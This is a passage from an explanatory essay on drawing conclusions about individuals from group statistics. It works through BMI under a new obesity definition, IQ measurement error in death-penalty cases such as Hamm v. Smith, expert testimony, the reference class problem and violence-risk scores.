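All of this concerns people above the BMI cut-off. Lin and colleagues object that Aryee and colleagues counted people as having excess fat only if they also had a high BMI, so the study could not identify anyone with excess fat below the cut-off. This objection is sound, although Lin and colleagues wrongly call the 98% a sensitivity when it is a positive predictive value.

In *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025) applied the commission's definition to 301,026 American adults, both above and below the BMI cut-off, whose height, weight, waist and hips had been measured. Of these adults, 42.9% were obese by BMI and 68.6% by the new definition.

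| | Meets the new definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI above the line | 128,314 | 678 | 128,992 |
| BMI below the line | 78,047 | 93,987 | 172,034 |
| Total | 206,361 | 94,665 | 301,026 |

Of the people above the BMI cut-off, 99.5% met the new definition. Of the people below it, 45.4% also met the definition, so the conclusion "no excess fat" was true of only 54.6% of them. The odds that a member of this cohort met the definition were 2.2 to 1 before taking BMI into account. A BMI above the cut-off multiplied those odds by about 87, to 189 to 1, while a BMI below it multiplied them by 0.38, to 0.83 to 1, which is close to even.

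People with a BMI below 30 also differ widely. The new definition applied to 23% of participants with a normal BMI and 66% of those in the overweight range, just under the cut-off. A doctor who records only that a patient is not obese discards that difference, although the BMI on the chart still shows which range the patient is in.

### What counts as excess fat

By these figures, a person with a BMI above 30 almost certainly meets the definition that BMI is being compared with, while a BMI below 30 gives little indication either way. However, that definition is itself made up of cut-offs, including one for BMI.

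Most people above the BMI cut-off needed only one high waist measure to be confirmed as having excess fat, and the easiest to meet was a waist of more than half their height. Of the people with a high BMI who met the new definition, 99.6% had a waist that large. The doctor's 1.75-metre patient would need a waist above 87.5 centimetres. A rower of that height with a 90-centimetre waist would meet this criterion even if he had very little fat. The 99.5% is therefore good evidence that people with a high BMI have waists above half their height, but weaker evidence that they have excess fat.

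The waist-to-height cut-off is easy for everyone else to meet as well. Al-Roub, Malik and colleagues found in *Body Mass Index and Anthropometric Criteria to Assess Obesity* that 80% of American adults exceed it. The new definition classified 75% of adults in their national survey as obese, including 87% of people in their fifties and at least 90% of those over sixty. They conclude that older people need their own thresholds. Confirming that someone has the target property means little when nearly everyone has it by definition. In *Excess Adiposity Without Obesity in a High-Risk Population*, a study of 1,465 Hispanic adults in Texas, 99.9% of those with a BMI of 30 or more had confirmed excess fat, but so did 94.1% of the whole group.

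Al-Roub and colleagues also tried a stricter waist-to-height cut-off of 0.6. Among people with a BMI between 30 and 40, the share who met the definition fell only from 100% to 98.7%. Among people with a BMI below 30, it fell from nearly 60% to about 30%, by calculation from their figures. Much of what BMI seems to miss therefore depends on whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.6, and the commission had said that this cut-off needed more research.

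A scan can estimate how much fat a person has, but it can't establish how much is too much. Against the scans that Lin and colleagues used, "excess fat" is true of 67% of people with a BMI above 30 and "no excess fat" is true of 87% of people below it, which reverses the asymmetry. Yet in the Texas study, where the body-fat cut-offs were 25% for men and 35% for women, body fat alone confirmed excess fat in 96% of people with a BMI of 30 or more. The studies' populations differ, but so do their cut-offs, by five percentage points for men and seven for women.

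Fourman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for obesity, so they followed participants for a median of four years and compared health outcomes, which are defined independently of waist size. Compared with people who were not obese by either definition, those with large waists but a BMI below the cut-off developed diabetes at 2.1 times the rate, had heart attacks, strokes or acute heart failure at 1.55 times the rate, and died at 1.2 times the rate, after adjustment for age, sex and race (and smoking for the last two). Their death rate was almost the same as that of people with a high BMI. This is the best evidence that the new definition identifies something real in people with a BMI below 30. It does not show that the cut-offs are in the right place, because a group's average risk can be high even if people who only just qualify for it are at no additional risk.

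A much larger study, published in *Nature* in November 2026, supports the new definition but found that BMI missed obesity less often. HealthDay's *Lancet Commission Diagnostic Framework Recommended for Obesity* (2026) gives its results for 844,108 adults in four cohorts. BMI alone missed obesity in 5.2 to 8.6% of participants, compared with 25.9% in the All of Us cohort. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of measures. The *Nature* study supplemented BMI with waist circumference and waist-to-height ratio, while Fourman and colleagues also counted waist-to-hip ratio, which was high in 91% of the people they reclassified as obese.

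### Fat, illness and the need for treatment

Even a patient who certainly has excess fat may be healthy. The commission calls excess fat "clinical obesity" if it has already impaired an organ's function or limited daily activities such as bathing and dressing, and "preclinical obesity" if it has not. In the All of Us cohort, 55% of people with a BMI above the cut-off had clinical obesity, so inferring illness from a high BMI would have been wrong for the other 45%.

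The inference is safer at very high values, but still far from certain. Fourman and colleagues found clinical obesity in 55% of men and 49% of women in the lowest of the three BMI classes of obesity (30 to 35 for most people), and in 65% of men and 63% of women in the highest (40 and above for most people). Among the heaviest patients, BMI may not separate the ill from the well at all. An international team studied 2,316 candidates for weight-loss surgery, 74% of whom had clinical obesity. RMF24's *Już nie BMI. Taka jest teraz nowa definicja otyłości* reports that at the British centre the average BMI was 47.5 among patients with clinical obesity and 48.5 among those without it. Above 40, a doctor can safely assume excess fat but still has to find out whether the patient is ill.

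A BMI in the normal range does not rule out clinical obesity either. In a June 2026 research letter summarized by HealthDay (2026), Elhence and colleagues found clinical obesity in 26.1% of American adults with a normal BMI, compared with 10.3% in the All of Us cohort. Estimates of how common it is among people with obesity vary even more. The figure is 23 to 31% in the *Nature* study and 83% in the American survey that Schiborn and colleagues analyzed. *Unpacking adiposity*, a review of obesity definitions, cites an estimate that only 9.7% of American adults have clinical obesity, whereas both Fourman and colleagues and Schiborn and colleagues put it at 36%. The review concludes that so much variation makes it hard to tell how useful the category is.

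The main difficulty is the requirement that excess fat *caused* the impairment. High blood pressure, sore knees and breathlessness have many causes. Schiborn and colleagues found at least one of the commission's signs in 83% of American adults with confirmed obesity, but also in 63% of adults without it. Having at least one sign was thus only 1.3 times as common among people with obesity, so finding one in a heavy patient is weak evidence that fat caused it. The 26.1% in the June study is best read as the share of people with a normal BMI who have a large enough waist and a health problem. Fourman and colleagues point out that a doctor could test whether fat was the cause by treating the obesity and seeing whether the organ recovered, but that the doctor needs the diagnosis to justify the treatment.

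The state of the organs seems to affect the risk of death far more than fat does. Among All of Us participants, those with clinical obesity died at 2.7 times the rate of those with neither obesity nor organ trouble, and those with organ trouble but no obesity died at 2.8 times that rate. Preclinical obesity made no detectable difference to mortality, though it more than tripled the rate of new diabetes.

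Doctors use BMI to decide whom to treat. American rules allow weight-loss drugs at a BMI of 30, or 27 with a related condition such as high blood pressure. Among All of Us participants, excluding people with diabetes who could already get the newer drugs, 51% of those who qualified did not have clinical obesity, and 22% of those with clinical obesity did not qualify. BMI is still relevant to treatment, even if these rules seem to select patients badly when judged by who is ill. The large trials of these drugs also chose their patients by BMI, so a patient with a BMI of 32 resembles the people in whom researchers tested them. A patient with a BMI of 24, a large waist and a failing organ may be much sicker yet have no such trial to rely on. The commission did not formally review evidence on how well treatments work.

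Whether people who are well but have excess fat should be treated depends on what would happen without treatment. In the *Nature* study, between 77% and 91% of people with preclinical obesity did not progress to clinical obesity within ten years, which is a reason not to give all of them drugs. But Muniyappa, Chukir and colleagues (2026), in *Defining disease or delaying care*, worry that the new categories could unintentionally restrict care, and a patient progressing towards diabetes would have reason to agree. BMI can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about the benefits and drawbacks of early treatment.

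### Screening and diagnosis

A doctor can use the same number either to reach a conclusion or to decide whom to examine. If a high BMI only leads the doctor to measure a waist, a false alarm takes only a minute to correct, so *L* in the formula is small and the cut-off should be low. If nobody checks further and the label goes into an insurance file, *L* is larger and the cut-off should be higher. Visaria and colleagues reason this way about the new definition in an August 2026 study that epocrates summarises. For decisions about individual patients, where false labels do harm, they prefer to use waist circumference alone, or either a high BMI or a large waist, because the full definition produces many more false positives.

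The commission wants to keep BMI for screening and stop using it for diagnosis, but by its own definition of obesity, a BMI cut-off of 30 is much better for diagnosis than for screening. If doctors had measured waists only in people above that cut-off in the All of Us cohort, they would have changed the diagnosis for 678 of those 128,992 people and missed 78,047 others, 38% of everyone who met the definition. Starting at a BMI of 25 would have meant measuring 91,644 more people, of whom 60,621 met the definition, and would have cut the share missed to about 8%. Under the new definition, most of the additional effort should therefore go to people with a BMI below 30.

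The commission's rules have two BMI cut-offs, one at 30, where a patient needs further measurement, and one at 40, where further measurement becomes unnecessary. The doctor's patient, at 32, falls between them. A waist of 110 centimetres, which is typical of people in the All of Us cohort with confirmed obesity and a high BMI, would leave little doubt that the patient has excess fat. A waist of 85 centimetres would be a good reason to ask whether the patient's weight comes from muscle instead, for example from rowing.

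## The error in a single score

The doctor could ignore chance error because a clinic's scale gives nearly the same reading every time. IQ tests are less repeatable. The same person might score 72 one day and 76 another, after sleeping better or making luckier guesses. In parts of the United States, a difference of a few points can decide whether the state may execute someone.

Test publishers scale IQ scores so that the population's average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and about 2.3% of people score lower. By convention, clinicians and courts have treated a score of about 70 or below as a sign of intellectual disability.

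Schneider (2022), in *Statistical and Clinical Interpretation Guidelines for School Neuropsychological Assessment*, explains measurement error by imagining that a child takes the same test many times, and that time rewinds after each attempt so that the child remembers nothing. The scores would scatter around an average, which psychologists call the child's true score. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error of measurement (SEM). Since nobody can rewind time, psychologists calculate it from the test's reliability:

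$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.97, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is about 2.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of scores fall within 1.96 SEMs of the true score, or about five points. An observed 72 is therefore consistent with a true score of about 67 to 77. With a reliability of 0.90, which still sounds high, the range would be about 63 to 81.

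Many test reports centre the range on an estimate of the person's true score rather than on the score they got. Someone with a very low score has probably had some bad luck, so the best estimate is a little closer to 100. For a score of 72 and a reliability of 0.97, the estimate is 100 − 0.97 × 28, or 72.8. The adjustment is much larger at a reliability of 0.80, where Schneider calculates that a child who scores 70 has an estimated true score of 76.

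The SEM describes only chance variation in scores. A true score may not measure intelligence well, since even "thoroughly awful tests have true scores", as Schneider puts it.

### The line at 70 in court

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The Court reasoned that such people are less blameworthy and that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). The Court left the states to decide who qualifies, but it cited clinical definitions that require significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, significant limitations in adaptive functioning (everyday skills such as communication, self-care and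 work), and onset before the age of 18.

Florida considered other evidence of intellectual disability only if a defendant had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so the state's courts rejected his claim. The Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). It held that Florida had treated an imprecise score as exact, and as conclusive when experts would have looked at other evidence. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. Texas judges had argued that Moore's IQ must be in the upper part of that range because depression and the wish to avoid execution had probably lowered his score. The Supreme Court replied that other sources of error in a test cannot narrow its range.

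Neither ruling settled how wide the range should be, though its width can determine whether a court hears more evidence. In the next case, Joseph Clifton Smith scored 74 on a test in 2017. The 95% range for that score, 70 to 79, included 70, but the 90% range, 71 to 78, did not.

### *Hamm v. Smith*

Smith beat a man to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution* lists his five IQ scores. He scored 75 (1979) and 74 (1982) as a schoolboy, 72 the year after the murder, and 78 (2014) and 74 (2017) on the two most recent tests. Alabama requires a defendant to prove that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below. A federal district judge called the case close, considered how Smith coped in daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed in 2023, in an opinion that seemed to treat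 69, the low end of the range for his lowest score, as enough by itself. When the Supreme Court asked it to clarify, the appeals court said that it had weighed all the evidence together, and it rejected any rule based only on that low end.

The Supreme Court of the United States then agreed to decide how courts should treat several scores. On 21 May 2026, in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), it dismissed the case without answering that question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The vote was five to four, with the three liberal justices and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett in the majority (Associated Press, *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, 2026).

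Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, argued that the case was a poor one for setting a rule. All the parties accepted that the Constitution prescribes no single method for weighing several scores. None of the experts at the hearing, including Alabama's own, had combined Smith's scores by any of the methods the state later proposed, so the lower courts had never examined those methods. Sotomayor also defended the district judge's approach of considering each score's range and the experts' interpretations of the scores as a whole, as a handbook from the American Psychological Association recommends.

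Justice Thomas would overrule *Atkins*. He argued that the Eighth Amendment originally prohibited cruel methods of punishment, not the execution of particular kinds of people. The common law spared people who could not tell right from wrong, but Thomas estimated their IQs at around 25. He also complained that the lower courts had spared Smith merely because all five scores might be wrong.

Justice Alito's dissent discusses the statistics in the most detail. Justice Thomas joined all of it, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined everything except the part criticising the lower courts' treatment of Smith's scores. Alito would let courts reject a claim on scores alone if a sound method puts the defendant's IQ above 70. He named three such methods: an expert can calculate a composite score and its range, take the median (the middle score), or judge informally where the scores cluster.

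Alito's objection to relying on the low end of the lowest score is convincing. He imagined a defendant with twelve scores, ten of them in the 90s or at 100, one in the 80s and one of 71. Nobody would think this person's IQ was 70, but a rule based on the lowest score would still let the claim proceed. A calculation supports his objection in Smith's case too. If someone with a true score of 75 takes five tests with an SEM of 2.6, the lowest score will on average be about 72 and the highest about 78, which were Smith's lowest and highest scores. Chance alone could have produced the 72, and subtracting a further margin from it counts the same measurement error twice.

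Relying on the highest score is just as unsound, but Oklahoma does so by statute, barring the claim if any single score is 76 or above. Tymkovich (2026), in *Fuston v. Quick*, describes a defendant who scored 59, 69, 75 and 81. The state courts refused the defendant a hearing because of the 81. In August 2026 a federal appeals court let the death sentence stand, on the ground that no Supreme Court decision clearly required a hearing for someone with such mixed scores. A gap of 22 points is far too large for an SEM of 2.6 to explain. Something else must have affected at least one of the scores, and a rule based only on the highest gives nobody a reason to find out what it was.

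### Averages and composites

Suppose a defendant scores 75 on each of five tests, all with an SEM of 2.6. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. The standard error of the average is the SEM divided by √5, or about 1.2 points, so the 95% range shrinks to about 73 to 77, entirely above 70. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which supported Alabama, applied this principle to Smith's scores, combining them in several ways, and concluded that the probability of a true IQ below 70 was "remote".

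Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, argue that averaging overstates the intelligence of people who score below 100. Different intelligence tests overlap, but each also measures something of its own, and few people do equally badly on all of them. Averages of five scores are therefore less spread out across the population than single scores are, so an average of 75 is more unusual than a single 75. Weber and colleagues rescale the combined score to allow for this. When every test has the usual IQ scale and each pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, their formula for the composite of *k* scores with average *A* reduces to:

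$$\text{composite} = 100 + \frac{A - 100}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}}}$$

Suppose a person scores 75 on each of five tests that correlate at 0.8 with one another. About 48 in 1,000 people would score 75 or lower on a given test, but only about 35 would average 75 or lower across all five. The standard deviation of the five-test average is 0.917 times that of a single test, so the person's composite score is 100 − 25/0.917, or about 72.7. About 35 in 1,000 people would score below that on a single test.

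The average therefore estimates how many points the person would typically score on tests like these, while the composite estimates how far down the population their combined performance lies. The line of 70 marks a position in the population, so the composite is the better score to compare with it. Psychologists already use this method within each test when they add up several subtest results and rescale the total to give an IQ. It would be hard to justify accepting the rescaling within a test but not between tests.

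The difficulty is that the result depends on the correlation. Here is what the formulas of Weber and colleagues give for Smith's actual scores, which average 74.6, if each test has a reliability of 0.97:

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, independent errors | 74.6 | 72.3 to 76.9 |
| Composite, correlation 0.97 | 74.3 | 72.0 to 76.6 |
| Composite, correlation 0.9 | 73.5 | 71.1 to 75.9 |
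| Composite, correlation 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.8 to 74.8 |
| Composite, correlation 0.7 | 70.9 | 68.3 to 73.5 |

If the tests all measured exactly the same thing and differed only by chance, they would correlate at 0.97, and the composite would hardly differ from the average. If they correlate at 0.8, the composite's range includes 70, and two of the methods that Alito approves would lead to different outcomes for Smith. A court could reject his claim based on his median score of 74, but not based on the composite, because Alito would require its whole range to be above 70.

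That would entitle Smith to have the court consider other evidence, but he would probably fail to prove an IQ of 70 or below on the scores alone. The best estimate of his IQ is above 70 at every correlation in the table, and would fall below 70 only if the tests correlated at less than about 0.65. The correlations between his tests are hard to know because he took them over 38 years, and scores usually correlate less the further apart in time the tests are. Weber and colleagues suggest that a method based on the median may be preferable when nobody can estimate the correlations.

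Few people who combine scores seem to consider how the scores correlate. Weber and colleagues gave psychology students and a few psychologists a case in which a client had scored 115, 130 and 145 on three tests that correlated at 0.5. The composite score is 137. Of the 75 participants who knew the IQ scale, 58 gave the simple average of 130, one gave 135, and none mentioned the correlations. Most participants were students, so the survey is weak evidence about experienced practitioners. IAP's *Applied Psychometrics 101 report 10* (2011) had already argued that psychologists who rely on such home-made composites should warn courts about the hidden error.

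Even experts can get the direction of the error right for the wrong reason. Sotomayor quotes a brief in which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) says that when several scores lie close together and far from 100, the true score is probably even further away. The AAIDD attributes this to regression to the mean, but regression to the mean is why Schneider moves a low score *up*, towards 100. Rescaling several imperfectly correlated scores is what lowers the estimate.

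### Errors that more tests do not remove

Averages and composites both become more precise as the number of tests grows, if the errors differ from test to test. But some errors repeat across tests. A person who has met a type of puzzle before may solve it faster the next time, and this practice effect raises later scores, while boredom with repeated testing can lower them.

Ageing norms usually raise scores. Publishers set the average of 100 by testing a sample of people when the test is new. During much of the twentieth century, performance improved by roughly three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Someone who took a ten-year-old test during that period would have scored about three points too high, because they were compared with an earlier, lower-scoring population. If all of Smith's scores were three points too high for this reason, his corrected average would be 71.6,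 and his composite at a correlation of 0.8 would be 69.0.

Alito, citing works on psychiatric diagnosis and IQ testing, argued that higher scores are more trustworthy because anxiety, tiredness and faking all lower a score while nothing raises it. But practice and old test norms can both raise a score. Faking is a reasonable worry when a low score could save the defendant's life, but it does not easily explain Smith's results. He scored 75 and 74 as a schoolboy, long before the murder, and averaged about the same afterwards.

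Errors may also come from the person or the setting. If poor English, for example, lowers someone's score on every test, averaging the scores will not remove the error. Suppose that shared errors of this kind have a standard deviation of three points. The variances (squared standard deviations) of the two sorts of error add up, but only the chance part shrinks with more tests:

$$\text{standard error of the average} = \sqrt{\frac{2.6^2}{k} + 3^2}$$

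For five scores of 75, the range is then about 69 to 81 instead of 73 to 77, and a hundred tests would hardly narrow it. A composite has the same weakness, and shared errors can even make it look better than it is, because they make the tests agree more closely. The Supreme Court observed in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one repeatedly administered badly, may produce similar scores each time. Alito answers that a defendant can ask the court to disregard a flawed score. That is fair, but someone has to look beyond the scores to discover the flaw.

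### Scores and daily life

The clinical definition of intellectual disability requires both low intellectual functioning and poor everyday (adaptive) functioning, so no number of IQ tests can show that someone has the disability. The dispute is about whether scores can show that someone does *not* have it. A person who clearly does not meet the first requirement does not qualify, however poorly they function day to day. Alito's position depends on this logic, and it is sound if the first requirement is an IQ of 70 or below.

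Alabama's definition does put that number in the first requirement. But clinicians require "significantly subaverage" intellectual functioning, for which an IQ score is evidence. The psychiatric manual that Sotomayor cites warns that a person with an IQ above 70 may have adaptive problems so severe that they function like someone with a lower score. A precise enough estimate above 70 rules out intellectual disability if the definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, but even a precise score can be misleading if it is a proxy for the condition. The doctor's word "obese" has the same ambiguity. The Arc, a disability organisation, treats the score as a proxy and argues that several scores can help clinicians but cannot replace their judgment or evidence of how a person functions in daily life.

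Alito replied that facts about daily life cannot show where a person's IQ falls within its range. He thought it absurd to lower an estimate of Smith's IQ because Smith had no bank account and had difficulty buying groceries. This goes too far, because if such difficulties are more common among people of low intelligence, they are some evidence of it by the rule for odds. But nobody in the case measured how strong that evidence is, and a judge who counts the same difficulties towards both requirements nearly reduces the two to one.

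The two sides also disagree about which evidence matters most to a defendant's culpability. *Amicus Brief of Professor Katie Kronick* (Kronick, 2025) argues that it is adaptive functioning. Alito thought details such as whether a defendant cooked his own meals were much less relevant than his ability to control himself or understand consequences.

Evidence about daily functioning can also be wrong. Smith's lawyers said that at the time of the crime he read at a fourth-grade level and did arithmetic at a kindergarten level, but a later test put his reading at an eleventh-grade level, which experts on both sides called inconsistent with intellectual disability. The lower courts admitted that the outcome depended largely on which expert the judge believed, a choice that has no standard error of measurement. Alito feared that without clear rules about IQ, such cases would become battles of experts.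 Even when experts agree that a defendant is ineligible for execution, his claim can fail. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that experts for both the defence and the state had reached that conclusion about Victor Saldaño. A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Supreme Court declined to hear Saldaño's, and Texas will probably execute him.

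## From group statistics to one individual

Interpreting Joseph Smith's five IQ scores requires the average of 100, the tests' reliability and the correlations between them, which all come from testing other people. Similarly, the doctor who uses a patient's BMI to estimate their body fat relies on studies of other people. Anyone who uses a proxy therefore has to draw a conclusion about an individual from data about a group, and lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have disagreed about when this is legitimate.

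### Framework and diagnostic evidence

*Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies that finding to the case at hand. In one of its examples, an eyewitness has identified a defendant of another race. A psychologist who tells the jury that people are on average worse at recognising strangers of another race is giving framework evidence. The psychologist would be giving diagnostic evidence by adding that this witness was mistaken, or had a 27% chance of being right.

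A judge deciding whether to admit either kind has to consider the same five things, but Faigman and colleagues propose different tests for each:

| | Framework evidence | Diagnostic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the studies carry over to circumstances like these? | Does the expert's ordinary work answer the question before the court? |
| Qualifications | Knowledge of the research | Skill and experience in examining individuals |
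| Validity | Rigorous testing, with known error rates | Checks on the expert's past judgments or, failing that, an accepted procedure |
| Helpfulness | Will jurors learn something they did not know? | Could jurors apply the general finding without help? |
| Prejudice | Might jurors give the finding too much weight? | Does the opinion go far beyond the research? |

The general finding about race does well on these tests. Researchers had examined it in 39 laboratory studies, and there are good reasons to expect the result to hold outside the laboratory. The opinion about the particular witness does badly because psychologists have no procedure for picking out which identifications are wrong, and they don't normally find out afterwards whether their guesses were right. Nearly all eyewitness researchers accept this limit, but some courts do not. A North Carolina court approved the exclusion of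 an expert partly because the expert had not interviewed the witnesses.

Diagnostic evidence always depends on a sound general finding, but such a finding may not support any diagnosis. Even a good diagnosis may not answer the question being asked. In *Organized Common Sense*, Faigman and Lesikar (2015) describe a patient who takes an anticoagulant on a doctor's advice, has a stroke and sues the manufacturer. The doctor can recognise a stroke, and studies have established that anticoagulants raise the risk of one kind of stroke. But the court needs to know whether the drug caused this patient's stroke, which doctors get little training in determining.

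Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 1,000 similar patients have a stroke without the drug and 3 in 1,000 have one with it. If the drug never prevents a stroke and never merely hastens one that would have happened anyway, it causes a third of the strokes among people who take it. The probability that it caused the plaintiff's stroke is therefore one third, which is too low for a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. The statistics alone could favour the plaintiff only if the drug more than doubled the risk, and even then they would not show which patients' strokes it had caused.

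American federal courts now usually separate general from specific causation in such cases. Faigman and colleagues found 17 decisions that substantively discussed the two from before 1993, when the Supreme Court told judges to check the validity of scientific testimony, and 512 from the two decades after. With other kinds of expert evidence, courts have mostly followed the habits of each profession. DNA testing is far more powerful than firearm or bite-mark comparison, yet DNA analysts give the probability that a random person would match, while experts on firearms and bite marks have claimed matches that excluded everyone else in the world.

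Faigman and colleagues criticise this deference, but their own proposal also relies on custom. They would let doctors but not social psychologists diagnose individuals in court, partly because only doctors do so at work. The psychologists Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida object that applying science to a single case is always a matter of probability, and that how confident an expert can be depends on the evidence. They are right that custom is a poor guide, since bite-mark experts also had established practices. A much better test is whether anyone has checked the expert's earlier judgments about individuals. Predictions of violence often can't be checked where it matters most, because a court that believes the prediction locks the person up, and nobody learns what the person would have done.

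### The reference class problem

An expert who sticks to general findings still has to choose which group to describe. Suppose a prisoner aged 65 applies for release. Of 100 earlier prisoners with the same score on a risk questionnaire, 44 committed another violent offence. Of 50 earlier prisoners over 60, 5 did. The prisoner fits both groups, so the expert could put the risk at either 44% or 10%.

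The obvious remedy is to look at earlier prisoners who had that score *and* were over sixty. This requires their records, because the rates for the two separate groups do not determine the rate for prisoners in both. If ten prisoners were in both groups, anywhere from none to five of them could have reoffended, a rate of 0 to 50%. Suppose someone finds the records and three of the ten reoffended. With such a small sample, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 11% to 60%, which includes the original 44% and nearly includes the 10%. Adding a third fact about the prisoner, such as a recent stroke, might leave one earlier case or none.

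Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which class to use when there are good statistics for two overlapping classes and none for the overlap, or how much data makes a statistic reliable. Considering only relevant facts probably rules out shoe size, but it doesn't settle whether to classify by age or by score, since both go with large differences in reoffending.

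Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main theories of probability face the problem, though people often treat it as a defect of frequentism, which defines a probability as a rate in a class. Some theories escape it, such as one that lets people hold any degrees of belief that are mutually consistent. But such a theory gives the parole board no reason to let those degrees of belief guide its decision. Hájek thinks any theory informative enough to guide anyone will meet the problem in some form.

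Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which number is the prisoner's real probability of reoffending. He dissolves it by treating all probabilities as conditional. The probability of reoffending is 44% given the score and 10% given an age over sixty, and both can be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities the board should act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

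Doctors cannot avoid the reference class problem by reinterpreting probability either. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposes that they treat a probability about a patient as a credence, or degree of belief, about that one case. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should inform that belief. A parole board with a credence about the prisoner would face the same problem, since it could not decide between 10% and 44% by examining its own beliefs.

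The board can at least insist that every figure come with its reference class. "A 44% risk" is incomplete without one, and an advocate can choose whichever class suits the client. The choice hardly matters when two defensible classes give similar rates, but if they give 10% and 44%, a board that hears only one figure will be more confident than it should be.

### The dispute over violence-risk scores

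Courts that decide on bail, parole or preventive detention often receive scores of this kind. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, set out the results for one instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Researchers followed 618 people for up to ten years after release:

| Category | People | Violent again | Share | 95% range, each category alone | 95% range, fitted curve |
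|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% | 4–17% | 5–10% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% | 16–24% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 34–54% | 40–51% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 66–80% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% |

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, a response to critics of their work on such instruments, ask how precisely tools built from data on groups can estimate risk in individual cases, when people use them for life-and-death decisions. Their own answer was that the margin of error for an individual is so large that the results are "virtually meaningless". They reached it with a standard formula, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, for the range around an observed proportion $\hat\theta$ in a sample of *n*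 people:

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% range, *z* is 1.96. In category 5, 41 of 116 people were violent again, so $\hat\theta$ is 0.35 and *n* is 116, and the formula gives a range of 27 to 44% for the group. To get a range for an individual, Hart and his co-authors kept the 0.35 but set *n* to 1, which gives 3 to 91%. They found similarly wide individual ranges in every category, so even the ranges for the highest and lowest categories overlapped.

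A prediction about one person is much less certain than a prediction about a hundred, but Imrey and Dawid show that the calculation does not measure that uncertainty. It uses an observed proportion of 0.35 in a sample of one, which is impossible because one person either was violent again or was not. Even with a possible proportion, 0 or 1, the formula is inaccurate for so small a sample. If the true risk is 20%, a 95% range based on one person includes it only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, setting *n* to 1 still produces a range for the rate in category 5. That range describes how poorly someone would know the rate after observing a single member.

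A rate can be known almost exactly while each outcome remains uncertain, as with tosses of a fair coin. If researchers followed a million people in category 5 and 35% of them were violent again, the range for the rate would be very narrow, but a prediction that the next person will not be violent would still have a 35% chance of being wrong. The 35% figure already expresses that uncertainty. Because the person will either commit violence or not, a range of 3 to 91% describes nothing further.

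Hart and his co-authors might answer that they meant the person's own risk, which may differ from the average for the category, rather than the group's rate or the outcome. Imrey and Dawid reply that no method can determine this risk from data that record one outcome per person. They imagine two populations. In one, every person has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If researchers draw two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The probabilities would also match for any other number of people, so researchers cannot tell from the results which population they sampled.

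The same reasoning shows that the range for category 5, 3 to 91%, cannot be a 95% range for an individual's risk. If everyone in the category has a 35% risk, the range contains everyone's risk. If 35% are certain to be violent and the rest never will be, each person's risk is either 100% or 0%, and the range contains no one's. The range might therefore contain every individual's risk or none, and we have no way to find out which.

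Repeated observations would separate the two populations. If researchers could observe each person through five similar periods, those with fixed fates would give the same result every time, whereas only about 9% of people with a steady 60% risk would do so. Neurologists can do this with epileptic seizures, and a patient's own record then supports an estimate of that patient's own risk. Nobody can run the experiment with violent offenders, so Imrey and Dawid call the output of a risk score *individualised* rather than individual. It is a rate for people who resemble the offender in certain respects, and the phrase "her risk" misleads by suggesting a property of the offender herself. *On Individual Risk* (2014), a separate paper by Dawid, surveys the many other meanings people have given to "individual risk".

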